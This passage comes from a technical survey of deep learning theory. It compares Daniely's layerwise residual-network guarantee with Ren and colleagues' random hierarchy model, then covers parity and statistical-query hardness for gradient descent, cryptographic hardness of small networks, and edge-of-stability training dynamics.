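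The tolerance ξ and the bound B describe how demanding a hierarchy is. The tolerance is how far each estimate may be from ±1 before the polynomial stops working. Within that tolerance, the polynomial's absolute value must lie between 1 and B.

### The network and its loss

Daniely's network is residual and convolutional. At each position g of an image or a text, a block computes

x_g ← x_g + Wσ(U x̄_g + b),

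where x̄_g joins the vectors at g and at nearby positions, and all positions share the same U, b and W. The inner weights U and b keep their random starting values. The outer weights W start at zero, and SGD trains them. The vector x_g has one entry per label, and a fixed orthogonal matrix at the end of the network turns it into predictions. The first layer has the same form but no skip connection, since the input may have a different number of entries. The activation σ must be bounded with limited slope, so tanh qualifies and the ReLU does not.

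Every W starts at zero, so every block starts as the identity. SGD trains the blocks in order, and while it trains one, the later blocks pass its output on unchanged. The network's predictions are then the previous block's predictions plus a linear function of W, so training the block is a convex problem. The skip connections let each block add to the predictions it receives instead of recomputing them.

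The loss is unusual. Let z be the prediction for a label multiplied by its correct value, so that z is positive when the sign is right. For n examples with p positions each, the loss is

max(0, 1 − 2Bz) + (1/(4np)) max(0, 1 − z/(1 − ξ/2))

for z between 0 and 1, and infinite otherwise. The first term asks for the right sign with a margin of 1/(2B), and the second gently pushes z towards 1. The infinite part forbids mistakes on the training set. A label that the network cannot learn yet can stay at a prediction of zero, where the loss is finite.

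### How each block refines the labels

The proof starts by showing that the first layer learns all the first-level labels. With enough random units, some weighted sum of them comes close to any given low-degree polynomial on all the training examples. Since the problem is convex, SGD finds weights that do about as well as the ones in that sum, or better.

After that, the following blocks make correct predictions more confident. Consider the polynomial

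q(x) = 1.5x − 0.5x³,

which leaves −1, 0 and 1 where they are and moves every number in between away from 0. For example, it takes 0.3 to 0.44 and 0.44 to 0.61. A block can approximate q with its random units, and its trained weights must do about as well or better, so the loss on a correctly predicted label keeps falling. When all the labels of one level are within ξ of ±1, the polynomials for the next level have the right sign, and a single further block learns that level. The cycle then starts again.

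For this to work through all r levels, the theorem requires a depth of

L > r(⌈ln(8np/ξ)/γ⌉ + 1), where γ = min(1/B, ξ)/32

and the half-brackets mean rounding up. Take three levels, B = 10, ξ = 0.1 and np = 10⁶. Then γ is 1/320 and the logarithm is about 18.2, so each level needs 5,825 blocks and the whole network needs 17,475. If every label depends on only two simpler ones, Daniely shows that B = 3 and ξ = 1/8 are enough, but this still gives about 13,800 blocks.

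Most of this depth seems to come from the proof rather than the task. For B = 10, the refinement argument can start from a margin as small as 0.025. Applying q exactly ten times takes 0.025 to 0.93, which is within the tolerance of 0.1. If blocks did this, about a dozen per level would be enough. But the proof guarantees only that each block lowers the loss by 0.3%, and it requires the average loss to fall by a factor of tens of millions so that no single example can still be far from its label.

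The other bounds are even further from practice. The number of random units per block grows as 1/γ^(4+2K), which is about 10²⁰ for K = 2 and γ = 1/320. The bound on the error for new examples contains the same factor, multiplied by L² and divided by n, so it is informative only for more than about 10²⁸ examples. With the values used above, where n is at most a million, the theorem guarantees a perfect fit to the training set but gives no useful bound on the error for new data.

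This theorem covers more complex functions than earlier guarantees, which, according to Daniely, covered only functions that a circuit of logarithmic depth can compute. Here the depth can be polynomial. The theorem applies to any circuit of polynomial size if the output of every gate is one of the labels, even if the circuit computes a cryptographic function that would probably be impossible to learn from the final label alone. The range of functions covered therefore depends as much on the strong supervision as on what the network can do.

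### A teacher who knows part of the circuit

Whether such labels exist in practice is an empirical question. Daniely argues theoretically that they might, using a "brain dump" model of a human teacher. The teacher's brain is a circuit with r levels of d gates, and each gate depends on K gates in the level below. The teacher cannot describe the circuit but can answer many questions about an example, such as whether it contains wheels, windows or dark areas. Each answer is a majority vote among a few randomly chosen gates in one level, some with their signs reversed.

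With enough such answers, the labels form a hierarchy of low complexity with high probability. To see why, suppose that each vote involves three gates. The vote matches a given gate unless the other two both differ from it, so a random vote matches it 75% of the time. Adding up all the votes that include a gate, with the right signs, therefore recovers the gate's value almost exactly. Every label at the next level is a majority vote among simple functions of these gates, so it is also a polynomial threshold function of the votes. The theorem requires only that a suitable polynomial exist, so the learner does not have to carry out this reconstruction separately.

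The number of labels per level must grow faster than k²d log N, where k is the number of gates in a vote and N is the number of possible inputs. With k = 3, d = 100 and all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs possible, this is about 62,000 labels per level for every training example. Daniely compares the internet to a huge collection of such labels, from trivial to very complex, and suggests that this explains part of the success of large language models. He does not test this, and leaves checking real data for such a hierarchy to future work.

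Random votes are also a generous assumption, because they cover every gate of every level about equally, whereas people mostly name things they are aware of. If some intermediate steps never influence any label, the reconstruction fails at those steps, and later steps that depend on them may fail too.

Daniely calls the strong supervision an inherent limitation. Each example must come with all of its labels, but in practice a photograph of a dog is usually labeled only "dog", without "animal", "fur" or "curved line". Other algorithms can learn these hierarchies from one positive label per example, but nobody has proved that gradient descent on a neural network can. Daniely also lists as limitations the non-standard loss, the layerwise training, the fixed orthogonal output matrix, and the requirement that the hidden vectors have exactly one entry per label.

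### Random hierarchy models

Ren and colleagues need only the final label, but they assume much more about the inputs. Their data come from a random hierarchy model, which Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) introduced in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* to measure how many examples deep networks need.

The model generates an input from its label. One of P rules, chosen at random, replaces the label with s symbols. Each of those symbols is replaced in the same way with s symbols of the next level, so the input has s^L symbols after L levels. Every level has its own vocabulary of V symbols. A patch of s symbols has only one possible parent, so the input determines the label. Patches with the same parent are synonyms.

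Here is a small grammar with s = 2, P = 3 and L = 2. The labels are A, B and C:

- A becomes aa, ab or ba; B becomes bb, bc or ca; C becomes cc, cb or ac.
- a becomes 11, 12 or 21; b becomes 22, 23 or 31; c becomes 33, 32 or 13.

The label A might become ab and then 1231. The learner receives only the pair (1231, A), not the intermediate symbols or the rules. If it could identify 11, 12 and 21 as synonyms, it could replace all three with a single symbol. Doing this for every patch would halve the input's length, and repeating the step would lead to the label.

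### How the label reveals synonyms

Synonyms have the same statistical relation to the label. In the example, a pair of intermediate symbols that starts with a must be aa, ab or ac. Two of these pairs come from A and one from C, and these proportions are the same whether the a becomes 11, 12 or 21. The table gives the probability of each label for every possible first patch.

| First patch | Parent | A | B | C |
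|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11, 12 or 21 | a | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 22, 23 or 31 | b | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 33, 32 or 13 | c | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Anyone who counts how often each label occurs with each first patch can therefore find the synonyms without seeing the intermediate symbols.

The differences get smaller with depth. The distance between any two rows of the table is 0.82, and it would be 0.47 with a third level of rules that follow the same pattern. Each level divides the distance by √3, or √P, because every symbol mixes the label probabilities of several possible parents.

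This gives a quick estimate of how many examples the learner needs. At the bottom of L levels, the distance is of order P^(−(L−1)/2). Estimating probabilities with an error of ε takes about 1/ε² observations, so the learner must see each patch about P^(L−1) times. There are VP patches, so it needs about VP^L examples. Cagnetta and colleagues found the same rule in experiments with convolutional networks. The test error fell below a tenth of the error of random guessing when the number of examples was close to the number of classes times P^L, whatever the vocabulary size.

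They also replaced patches of the input with synonyms and measured how much the hidden layers changed. From the second layer on, the representations became insensitive to these replacements at the same number of examples that the network needed to learn the task. Deep networks in the lazy regime did not do this and needed far more data, even when their architecture matched the hierarchy.

### A convolutional network that learns from one label

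Ren and colleagues use a network with one layer per level and train it from the input upwards. Each layer splits its input into separate patches of s symbols and computes random features of each patch (sines and cosines of random weighted sums). It then multiplies these features by a trained matrix W, which is the same for every patch. Gradient descent trains W to predict the final label from the first patch alone, minimizing the squared loss plus a small penalty on W.

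The best such prediction is the vector of label probabilities for that patch, shrunk somewhat by the penalty. The layer rescales it so that its entries add up to 1. Training on only the first patch loses nothing essential, because the same rules apply at every position. The top level has only one patch, which depends on the whole input.

Synonyms now have almost the same vector, and the next layer has to treat them as one symbol. For two vectors h and h′, the random features behave like the similarity

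exp(−‖h − h′‖²/(2σ²)).

Suppose that σ = 0.1, that the vectors of synonyms differ by 0.01 because of estimation errors, and that those of other patches differ by 0.47. The similarity is then 0.995 for synonyms and about 0.00002 for the rest. Random features therefore serve the same purpose as the explicit clustering step in Malach and Shalev-Shwartz's algorithm for images. They also keep errors from building up, since small differences within a cluster barely affect the next layer. The accuracy the proof requires of one layer depends only logarithmically on the accuracy it requires of the next.

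During training, each layer's output goes straight to the loss, bypassing the untrained layers above it. Ren and colleagues describe this as pretending that a residual link connects the layer to the output, though the finished network has no skip connections.

### When layers can be chained

Ren and colleagues call the general principle behind the proof shallow-to-deep chaining. They state it informally as three conditions under which layerwise training should succeed, though the conditions may not be necessary.

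The final output must be correlated with its lower-level parts, or the first layer has nothing to learn from. Let the inputs be fair coin flips of ±1. If the target is x₁x₂x₃x₄, the product x₁x₂ is uncorrelated with it, and a first layer that can only multiply pairs finds no signal. If the target is

x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄,

the first layer finds both pairs, and the second multiplies them together. Ren and colleagues sketch an argument that layerwise training learns much deeper targets of this kind.

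A hierarchy does not guarantee such correlations. *Noise Sensitivity and Learning Lower Bounds for Hierarchical Functions* (Li and Mossel, 2025) proves that functions built up from nonlinear functions of separate, independent inputs are noise sensitive, meaning that changing a small random fraction of the inputs makes the output almost unpredictable. In a random hierarchy model, the symbols all descend from the label, so they are not independent, which is why the signal shrinks only by a factor of about √P per level.

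The signal must also be clean, so that lower layers do not overfit to the higher ones. In a random hierarchy model, this follows from conditional independence. Once the symbols of the first patch at some level are known, the lower-level symbols chosen to represent them contain no more information about the label. A layer that predicts the label from this patch therefore gains nothing by learning those details.

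Finally, the lower-level features must be identifiable from the values that the layer fits, though these values need not be the true symbols. In the small grammar, the first layer outputs (2/3, 0, 1/3) where the grammar has an a, which works just as well because b and c have different vectors. The condition fails if two symbols have the same label probabilities. For example, if rules were swapped between the labels so that a and b came first equally often under every label, the first patch alone would not distinguish a from b.

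Ren and colleagues assume that this does not happen, and prove that it rarely does when the rules are random. They let V and P grow like log d, where d = s^L is the input length, and draw the rules at random, with every symbol equally common in first position. With high probability, the label probabilities of any two non-synonymous patches at level l then differ by at least (20P)^(−(l−1)/2).

### From 65,536 examples to 64

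The theorem guarantees that the network learns the label from about P^L examples, up to factors that grow more slowly. For shallow networks, the conjectured number is P^(s^L). With P = 4 rules per symbol, s = 2 and L = 3, these numbers are

4³ = 64 and 4⁸ = 65,536.

If the vocabulary also has four symbols, 65,536 is the number of possible inputs, so a shallow network would have to be trained on a sizeable fraction of everything the grammar can produce. The first number is polynomial in the input length d for fixed P and s, and the second is exponential.

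Only the first half of this comparison has been proved. The second half is supported by heuristic arguments and by experiments in which Cagnetta and colleagues trained two-layer networks on grammars with L = s = 2. The number of examples these networks needed grew in proportion to the number of possible inputs.

The figure of 64 is also only the leading factor, P^L, which the full bound multiplies by V²P²sL, among other factors. For V = 4, V²P²sL is 1,536, which raises the bound to about 98,000 examples. This is more than the number of possible inputs, so in an example this small the theorem is no better than memorising everything. The theorem does better with more levels. For L = 5 and random rules, the bound is about 10¹¹ examples, compared with about 2×10¹⁹ possible inputs. This estimate leaves out constants and logarithms but includes the factor of 20 that the proof loses at each level.

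The width is also polynomial, but large. In the example with L = 3, where inputs have only eight symbols, the proof requires about 10¹⁷ random features in the bottom layer, again ignoring constants and logarithms. Most of this width comes from requiring the features of different patches to be almost exactly perpendicular. Ren and colleagues did not try to make the width small.

The proof also assumes that the network is given s and splits the input exactly where one parent's symbols end and the next parent's begin, so it doesn't have to learn this part of the structure. Real images have no such boundaries, and practical convolutions use overlapping patches. Ren and colleagues leave open the case where the structure is unknown.

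### Comparing the two theorems

| | Daniely | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Any distribution | Generated by a grammar with known patch boundaries |
| Labels | All labels of all levels | Final label only |
| Skip connections | In every block after the first | None |
| Convolutions | Shared weights, overlapping neighbourhoods | Shared weights, separate patches |
| Depth | Thousands of blocks per level | One layer per level |
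| Nonlinearity | Any fixed, bounded function with limited slope | Sines and cosines |
| Loss | Infinite for any wrong sign | Squared loss with weight penalty |
| Error on new data | Bounded | Bounded |

The most important difference is which labels the learner gets. In Daniely's theorem it gets the intermediate results, and Ren and colleagues point out that this makes a clean signal almost automatic. In their own theorem the learner has to extract those results from the final label, which is possible only because the grammar makes every patch correlated with that label. Daniely's theorem doesn't need this correlation, so it also covers targets whose lower levels are uncorrelated with the final label.

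In both networks, the hidden representations change a great deal and become more useful from layer to layer. Within each layer, however, the nonlinear units keep their random weights, and training only changes how their outputs are combined. A practical residual block also trains its inner convolution, which is one reason it can work with 16 to 64 filters instead of a very large number of random units.

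Neither proof extends directly to joint training, because the input to each layer would change as the layer learned. Experiments suggest that joint training works at least as well on this kind of data. Cagnetta and colleagues trained all layers with ordinary SGD and needed only about as many examples as Ren and colleagues' leading term predicts. Daniely also expects joint training to be better, since a layer's features may be good enough for the next layer long before that layer's own loss nears zero. In the example with 17,475 blocks, all but three make predictions more confident after their signs are already right.

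## Functions that gradient descent cannot learn efficiently

A deep network of polynomial size can compute anything that a computer can compute in polynomial time, including functions that cryptographers designed to be unpredictable. The outputs of these functions look random to anyone without a secret key, so a learner that predicted them better than chance would break the cryptography. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) therefore rules out a polynomial-time method that learns every function such a network can express. The result assumes only that there are one-way functions, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert.

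This limits learning guarantees but not training guarantees, since a very wide network in the lazy regime can fit any labels.

Gradient descent also fails on some functions that other algorithms learn easily. The standard example is parity.

### Parity

Let the input x consist of d fair coin flips, each +1 or −1, and let S be a set of positions. The parity function on S is

p_S(x) = ∏_{i∈S} xᵢ,

which is +1 if an even number of the chosen entries are −1. The learner sees inputs with their labels and has to find S.

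A small network can represent any parity. The value of p_S depends only on the sum of the chosen entries, which takes |S| + 1 different values, so a zigzag function of that sum is enough. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) builds this function from one hidden layer of |S| + 1 ReLU units with moderate weights. Finding S is also easy with Gaussian elimination, because each example gives one linear equation modulo 2 for the unknown set when the entries and labels are written as 0 and 1. For d = 100, slightly more than 100 examples are usually enough.

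Gradient descent does far worse. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained networks with one hidden layer of 10d ReLU units on random parities. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as d grew, and at around d = 30 the networks did no better than chance in a reasonable time.

### How little the gradient reveals

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain the failure with a short calculation. Let f be the network's output and ∇f its gradient with respect to the weights. For the squared loss, the gradient of the population loss is

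E[f(x)∇f(x)] − E[p_S(x)∇f(x)].

Only the second term depends on S, so everything the gradient reveals about the target is in that term.

Two different parities are uncorrelated. Their product is the parity of the positions that belong to exactly one of the two sets, and its mean is zero. Each parity also has a mean square of 1. Let gⱼ be the j-th entry of ∇f, viewed as a function of the input. By Pythagoras's theorem, its squared correlations with all 2^d parities satisfy

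Σ_S E[p_S(x)gⱼ(x)]² ≤ E[gⱼ(x)²].

Adding this up over all the weights and dividing by 2^d gives the average over a randomly chosen target:

average over S of ‖E[p_S∇f]‖² ≤ G²/2^d, where G² = E‖∇f‖².

For d = 30, the part of the gradient that depends on the target is typically at most G/33,000. For d = 100, it is at most about 10⁻¹⁵ G. An estimate of the gradient from n random examples has an error of about G/√n, so n must reach about 2^d, the number of possible inputs, before the error is as small as the part that depends on the target.

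The same use of Pythagoras's theorem ruled out kernels for the composed targets of Allen-Zhu and Li. That argument relied on the kernel's features being fixed, but this one applies separately at each setting of the weights, so it also covers networks whose features change. The architecture affects the bound only through G, so skip connections, normalisation or extra depth cannot remove the factor of 2^d.

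If the learner knows that S has k elements, only C(d, k) parities remain and the bound becomes G²/C(d, k). The bound is exponentially small when k is proportional to d, but only polynomially small when k is fixed. Consistent with this, *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) shows that noisy full-batch gradient descent can learn random parities of k bits in polynomial time if and only if k stays bounded as d grows.

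### Statistical queries

A small gradient alone does not rule out learning, since an algorithm with exact arithmetic could magnify it. Michael Kearns's statistical query model, from the 1990s, formalizes the role of error. The learner chooses a function φ(x, y) with values between −1 and 1 and receives a number within τ of the function's average over the data. It can repeat this as often as it likes but never sees individual examples. Kearns proved, without relying on any unproven assumption, that no such learner can learn parities with polynomially many queries if 1/τ is also at most polynomial in d.

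This again follows from Pythagoras's theorem. Since y is ±1, any query has the form φ(x, y) = a(x) + b(x)y with |b(x)| ≤ 1. Its average for the target p_S is E[a] + E[b p_S], and at most 1/τ² parities can have a correlation above τ with b. For all the others, E[a] is a valid answer that does not depend on S. With τ = 0.001, each query rules out at most a million parities. For d = 100 there are about 10³⁰ parities, so ruling out half takes at least 6×10²³ queries.

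Each entry of the population loss gradient is an average of this kind, so gradient descent with an error of up to τ per entry is a statistical query algorithm. Training a network with a million weights for a million steps uses 10¹² queries, which is far too few to learn these functions.

Kearns's model lets an adversary choose the errors. Abbe and Sandon replace the adversary with Gaussian noise, which they add to the weights at every step. They prove that, for large enough d, no network of polynomial size learns parities with accuracy above ½ + 2^(−d/10), whatever its initial weights, if it trains for fewer than 2^(d/10) steps and the noise has variance at least 2^(−d/10). The step size and the gradient entries may be as large as 2^(d/10). For d = 1,000, noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻¹⁵ is enough to prevent learning. The proof compares training on the real labels with training on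 coin flips. The two gradients differ by so little that the noise hides the difference, and coin flips contain no information about S.

### One fixed parity

Kearns's theorem shows that every algorithm it covers fails on some parity, but not that any particular parity is hard. For example, an algorithm that always outputs the parity of all d bits succeeds on that function without any data, although ordinary networks fail to learn it.

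Symmetry extends the averaging argument from large classes of parities to many individual parities. A standard random initialisation treats all input positions alike, so a network that learns one parity of d/2 bits should learn every other parity of d/2 bits equally well. There are exponentially many of these, so the averaging argument applies. It does not apply to the parity of all d bits, because reordering the inputs leaves that function unchanged and so gives no other functions to average over.

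Shoshani and Shamir average over the random weights instead. For a ReLU unit, the gradient depends on how strongly the parity correlates with the region where the unit is active, as measured by

c(w) = E[p_S(x) 1(w·x > 0)].

They prove that for Gaussian w, the average of c(w)² is below 6e^(−|S|/4). The square equals an average over two independent inputs x and x′. Averaging over w first gives the probability that a random unit is active on both inputs, which depends only on x·x′. When this probability is expanded in powers of x·x′ and multiplied by p_S(x)p_S(x′), every term of degree below |S| averages to zero because it cannot contain all the bits in S. The remaining terms are exponentially small.

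Some weights give a strong signal, but gradient descent would have to find them by chance. For example, if w has equal entries on S and zeros elsewhere, c(w) can be of order 1/√|S|.

The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained by gradient descent from a standard Gaussian initialization with Gaussian noise added at every step. The loss is −E[f(x)p_S(x)], which is 0 for a network that outputs zero and −1 for one that computes the parity p_S. Unless the number of steps or another parameter is exponential in |S|, the weights follow a random walk and the loss is still within e^(−|S|/18) of zero, except with exponentially small probability.

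The theorem proves hardness only for parities much longer than those on which networks fail in experiments. With 2,000 inputs, 2,000 hidden units, noise of standard deviation 0.01 and 10,000 steps, it applies only to parities of at least about 1,200 bits, whereas the networks tested in 2017 already failed near 30 bits. For the squared loss, the proof works only for a network with a single ReLU unit, because with several units the distribution of the weights may lose its symmetry. Shoshani and Shamir conjecture that parity is hard for an extremely broad class of architectures, including when they are trained with SGD.

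### What single examples make possible

SGD does use individual examples, and Abbe and Sandon prove that this can make it as powerful as any other efficient learner. If some polynomial-time algorithm learns a class of functions from polynomially many examples, then SGD with one example per step can train a suitable polynomial-size network to the same accuracy, up to a vanishing error. The network's initial weights do not depend on which function in the class is the target.

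The network is engineered to work as a computer, with some of its weights serving as memory. The gradient on a single example changes these weights so that they store the example. Other parts of the network carry out the next step of an algorithm on the memory's contents. For parity, the algorithm can be Gaussian elimination. Averaging the gradient over all inputs would mix the examples together and lose the details the algorithm needs.

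How much of this information averaging destroys depends on numerical precision. Abbe and colleagues clip each gradient entry to between −1 and 1 and round it to a precision of about ρ. With a batch size b below 1/(8ρ), SGD can still simulate any learner that works from examples. Once b is well above log(d)/ρ², SGD can do no more than a statistical query learner. For batches of 128, a precision just finer than 1/1,024 is enough for the simulation. Full-batch training on n fixed examples needs a precision finer than 1/(8n). For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, that is 2.5×10⁻⁶, and single-precision arithmetic is finer. Statistical query bounds alone therefore do not rule out learning parity by SGD, or even by full-batch gradient descent on a dataset of this size.

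The theorem implies that any lower bound for SGD has to restrict the network. It gives no reason to expect ordinary networks to do better, because the simulation needs an architecture and initial weights that nobody would use for anything else, and the failures near d = 30 happened with SGD.

The statistical query model also does not capture every algorithm that can tolerate noise. Abbe and Sandon's simulation still works when the weights have small polynomial errors. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman (2000), in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, gave a polynomial-time algorithm that learns parities on the first O(log d log log d) bits even when some labels are flipped at random. No efficient statistical query algorithm can learn these parities.

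The model can also overstate how hard simple problems are for SGD. Barzilai and Shamir give the example of a label that equals one unknown entry of the input, y = xᵢ. SGD on a sparsely connected two-layer network finds i in about log d steps. In a version of the model with vector-valued queries, which seems a natural fit for gradients, the same task requires at least τ²d/2 queries. The bound treats the error as an arbitrary vector of length τ, but the actual sampling errors are spread evenly over the entries and never hide the one entry that always agrees with the label.

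### Ordinary stochastic gradient descent

Barzilai and Shamir avoid statistical queries altogether. Besides their bounds for targets with a high information exponent, they prove an exponential lower bound for ordinary one-pass SGD. The target is

y = sin(u·x),

where x is Gaussian and u is an unknown vector of length √d. This is a continuous relative of parity, since on inputs of ±1 a sine of the sum of the chosen entries can reproduce a parity. The theorem does not cover parity itself.

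Consider a unit whose weight vector has overlap s with the direction of u. The unit sees only the part of u·x that lies along its own weights. The rest is independent Gaussian noise with variance d(1 − s²), and averaging the sine over this noise multiplies it by

e^(−d(1−s²)/2).

For d = 100 and a random start with s = 0.1, this factor is about 3×10⁻²². The average gradient is practically zero, so the weights follow a random walk and s stays small.

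The network has one hidden layer of polynomial width with a common activation such as the ReLU, the step size is at most 1/d, and the loss is again a correlation. With high probability, the loss stays exponentially close to its starting value for at least exp(d^(1/3)) steps. This bound grows faster than any polynomial in d, but at d = 1,000 it is only about 22,000 steps, and the theorem may not apply at a dimension that small. At d = 10⁶ it is about 10⁴³ steps. Sine units do not help, even though each one has exactly the form of the target.

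For deep networks, Barzilai and Shamir's general theorem also requires an input dimension well above the width of the first layer. They could prove its condition on rare, very large gradients only for networks with one hidden layer. The condition excludes Abbe and Sandon's engineered network, where the gradients of some units vanish during training. Whether it holds for every network people would normally train is an open question.

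### Cryptographic hardness of small networks

Parity functions are hard to learn with gradient descent, although Gaussian elimination learns them easily. Hardness results based on cryptographic assumptions are stronger because they apply to every polynomial-time learner, and some of them hold for networks with very few layers.

Amit Daniely and Gal Vardi proved in 2021 that learning shallow ReLU networks is hard even with Gaussian inputs, assuming that local pseudorandom generators exist. Such a generator stretches a short random string into a polynomially longer one that no efficient test can distinguish from uniformly random bits, although each output bit depends on only a constant number of input bits.

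In 2022 Sitan Chen, Aravind Gollakota, Adam Klivans and Raghu Meka proved that ReLU networks with two hidden layers are hard to learn from Gaussian inputs and noiseless labels, assuming that learning with rounding is hard. In learning with rounding, an attacker has to find a secret vector from its inner products with known random vectors, computed modulo an integer and then rounded.

Neither assumption has been proved, and an efficient attack on one of these problems would remove the basis for the theorem that relies on it. Chen and colleagues also proved that statistical query algorithms need superpolynomial resources to learn two-hidden-layer networks, and that result would still hold after such an attack.

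The theorems for one hidden layer mainly assume Gaussian inputs and a planted target. These assumptions are not enough for two hidden layers, where a learning guarantee also requires restrictions on the target's weights. The theorems on hierarchical polynomials impose such restrictions by fixing the form of the intermediate function.

### A retrieval task built from parities

In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard Even When Vector Retrieval Is Geometrically Easy*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) ask whether this kind of hardness could affect search engines. In the systems they study, each document has a fixed vector, and a network called a query encoder turns each query into a vector. The system returns the documents whose vectors best match the query's vector.

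Wikum and colleagues found that, on nearly all of their 20 datasets, the document vectors would let a system with ideal query vectors return at least 95% of the relevant documents. Trained encoders rarely returned more than 50%. Wikum and colleagues then construct a task in which hidden parities of the query's keywords determine the relevant documents. A small ReLU network with one hidden layer solves it perfectly, but a statistical query learner needs exponentially many statistical queries to do better than random retrieval.

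The construction shows that such a gap can have a computational cause, but it is weak evidence that the measured gaps have one. On one group of datasets, the two fine-tuned encoders had a recall of 96% and 98% on training queries but only 15% and 25% on new ones. Having too few training queries could also explain this. On another dataset, the larger encoder reached only 7% on new queries, while a model that compares queries and documents word by word reached 99.8% after training on the same queries. For that dataset, at least, the encoder's structure seems a better explanation than a target that is hard to learn.

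### Hard targets without bad local minima

Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) show in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* that targets that are hard to learn need not create bad local minima. They study tree tensor networks, in which every node of a tree combines the vectors from its children through a trainable function that is linear in each vector separately. If every node has one child, this is a deep linear network. A node with two children can multiply its inputs, which lets the network compute any logical formula that uses each variable once. Parity is such a formula, so the class contains targets that gradient descent cannot learn efficiently.

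A network's weights are at a minimum-norm point if no weights with a smaller sum of squares compute the same function. The main theorem shows that if the network can represent the target, every minimum-norm local minimum of the population squared loss is a global minimum. Gradient flow that starts at a minimum-norm point stays among such points. A second theorem shows that at every other critical point, some node has less than full rank, so the network is using only part of its capacity. A computer has checked both proofs in Lean.

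For parity, the difficulty can come from a very flat saddle. Take a balanced binary tree that reads d bits, where d is a power of two and at least 4. It has d/2 nodes at the bottom, each reading two bits. If every entry of every node is ½, the network gives both possible answers a score of ½ on every input. Furman and colleagues prove that this is a saddle of order at least d/2: within a distance r of it, the loss can fall by at most a constant times

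r^(d/2+1).

The exponent is the number of nodes that have to change. The loss falls only if the output becomes correlated with the parity. A bottom node whose entries are all equal carries no information about its two bits, and a root whose entries are all equal cannot favour either answer. All d/2 bottom nodes and the root must therefore move away from ½, so any improvement contains a product of at least d/2 + 1 small changes. For d = 64 and r = 0.1, this is a constant times 10⁻³³.

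The three-weight example in the first section had a degenerate saddle for a similar reason, with one factor per layer. Here the tree has only six layers for 64 bits, and the flatness comes from the target. The Lean proofs do not include this result. Furman and colleagues do not prove that training passes near the saddle, so their explanation of why parity is hard remains a conjecture. Still, as with one-dimensional deep linear networks, the absence of bad local minima does not guarantee polynomial training time.

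### What a learning guarantee must assume about data

Abbe and Sandon's lower bound suggests a test for any proposed set of assumptions, based on the average squared correlation between two targets drawn at random from the class the assumptions allow. If this average shrinks faster than any inverse polynomial in d, noisy full-batch gradient descent cannot learn the class in polynomial time, whatever the network.

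By this test, assumptions about the inputs alone are too weak, because learning can be hard even when the inputs are fair coin flips or Gaussian vectors. Limiting the size of the target network does not help either, because parity needs only |S| + 1 hidden units. The assumptions have to relate the inputs to the labels, so that a simple feature of an input helps predict its label.

The positive results in earlier sections all involve a connection of this kind, through biased bits, a low information exponent, a random hierarchy model or a margin.

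Labels for intermediate results can help gradient descent learn a function that it cannot learn efficiently from the final label alone. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested this on groups of k small images, each showing a line that slopes up or down. Each group's label was the parity of its k slopes. They trained one network on this label alone for 20,000 steps, and another with the same architecture on both this label and the slope of each line for 2,500 steps. The network given the slopes was far more accurate, and as k grew, the other stopped making any progress. Daniely's theorem for deep residual networks also relies on extra labels of this kind, at every level.

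In photographs, labels are plausibly correlated with simple features. Even Allen-Zhu and Li's shallow network classified most CIFAR-10 images correctly, which would be impossible if the classes depended on image features only through something like a large parity. But a theorem about a deep residual network requires more than a correlation that the first few layers can use. Once these layers have learned their features, the label must still be correlated with simple functions of those features, and so on up to the last block. Nobody has yet measured these correlations level by level for real images.

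## Step sizes, normalisation and residual scaling in practical training

A guarantee applies in practice only if the data have learnable labels and the proof matches the training procedure. Most of the earlier proofs assume a simpler procedure than the 2015 recipe, with smaller step sizes, no batch normalisation and residual branches divided by L. Larger step sizes, batch normalisation and unscaled residual branches each invalidate a particular step in the proofs.

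### The edge of stability

The descent lemma guarantees progress only while sharpness stays below 2/η. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) measured sharpness during full-batch gradient descent and found that it usually rises to 2/η, then hovers at or just above that value. Meanwhile, the loss goes up and down from step to step but still falls over longer periods. They call this regime the edge of stability. They observed it in fully connected networks, convolutional networks, a Transformer, and a residual network with batch normalisation trained on the full CIFAR-10 dataset. Why sharpness rises is still unexplained.

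Smaller steps avoid this regime but make training very slow. Cohen and colleagues trained VGG, a convolutional network without skip connections, with batch normalisation and steps small enough to approximate continuous-time training, and its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,228. A constant step size that satisfies the descent lemma throughout would have to be below 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps. With a step size of 0.16, training took 329 steps.

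Cohen and colleagues tried shrinking the step size as sharpness rises, by setting η to 1/sharpness at every step. This makes the loss fall each time, but a constant step size of 1/(initial sharpness) did clearly better, even though the loss often rose. This is a practical drawback of theorems like Mu and Klabjan's, which set the step size from the current weights and loss. Theorems for very wide networks avoid the problem because sharpness rises less in wider networks and hardly changes in the lazy regime, so a step size chosen at the start remains safe.

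Practical training uses small batches, and with SGD the sharpness need not settle at any particular value. Larger steps and smaller batches both keep the sharpness lower.

### How large steps correct themselves

On a quadratic loss, steps that are too large are fatal. Take

F(w₁, w₂) = 10w₁² + ½w₂²,

whose sharpness is 20. Each step multiplies w₁ by 1 − 20η and w₂ by 1 − η. With η = 0.09, these factors are −0.8 and 0.91, and both weights shrink. With η = 0.11, the first factor is −1.2. Then w₁ changes sign at every step and grows, and after 50 steps it is about 9,000 times its starting value. Nothing stops the growth, because a quadratic has the same curvature everywhere.

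Tarmoun, MacDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent*, give an example where the curvature changes:

F(w₁, w₂) = e^(−w₁)w₂².

This is a valley along the w₁ axis. The curvature across it is 2e^(−w₁), so the valley gets flatter as w₁ grows. Gradient descent follows

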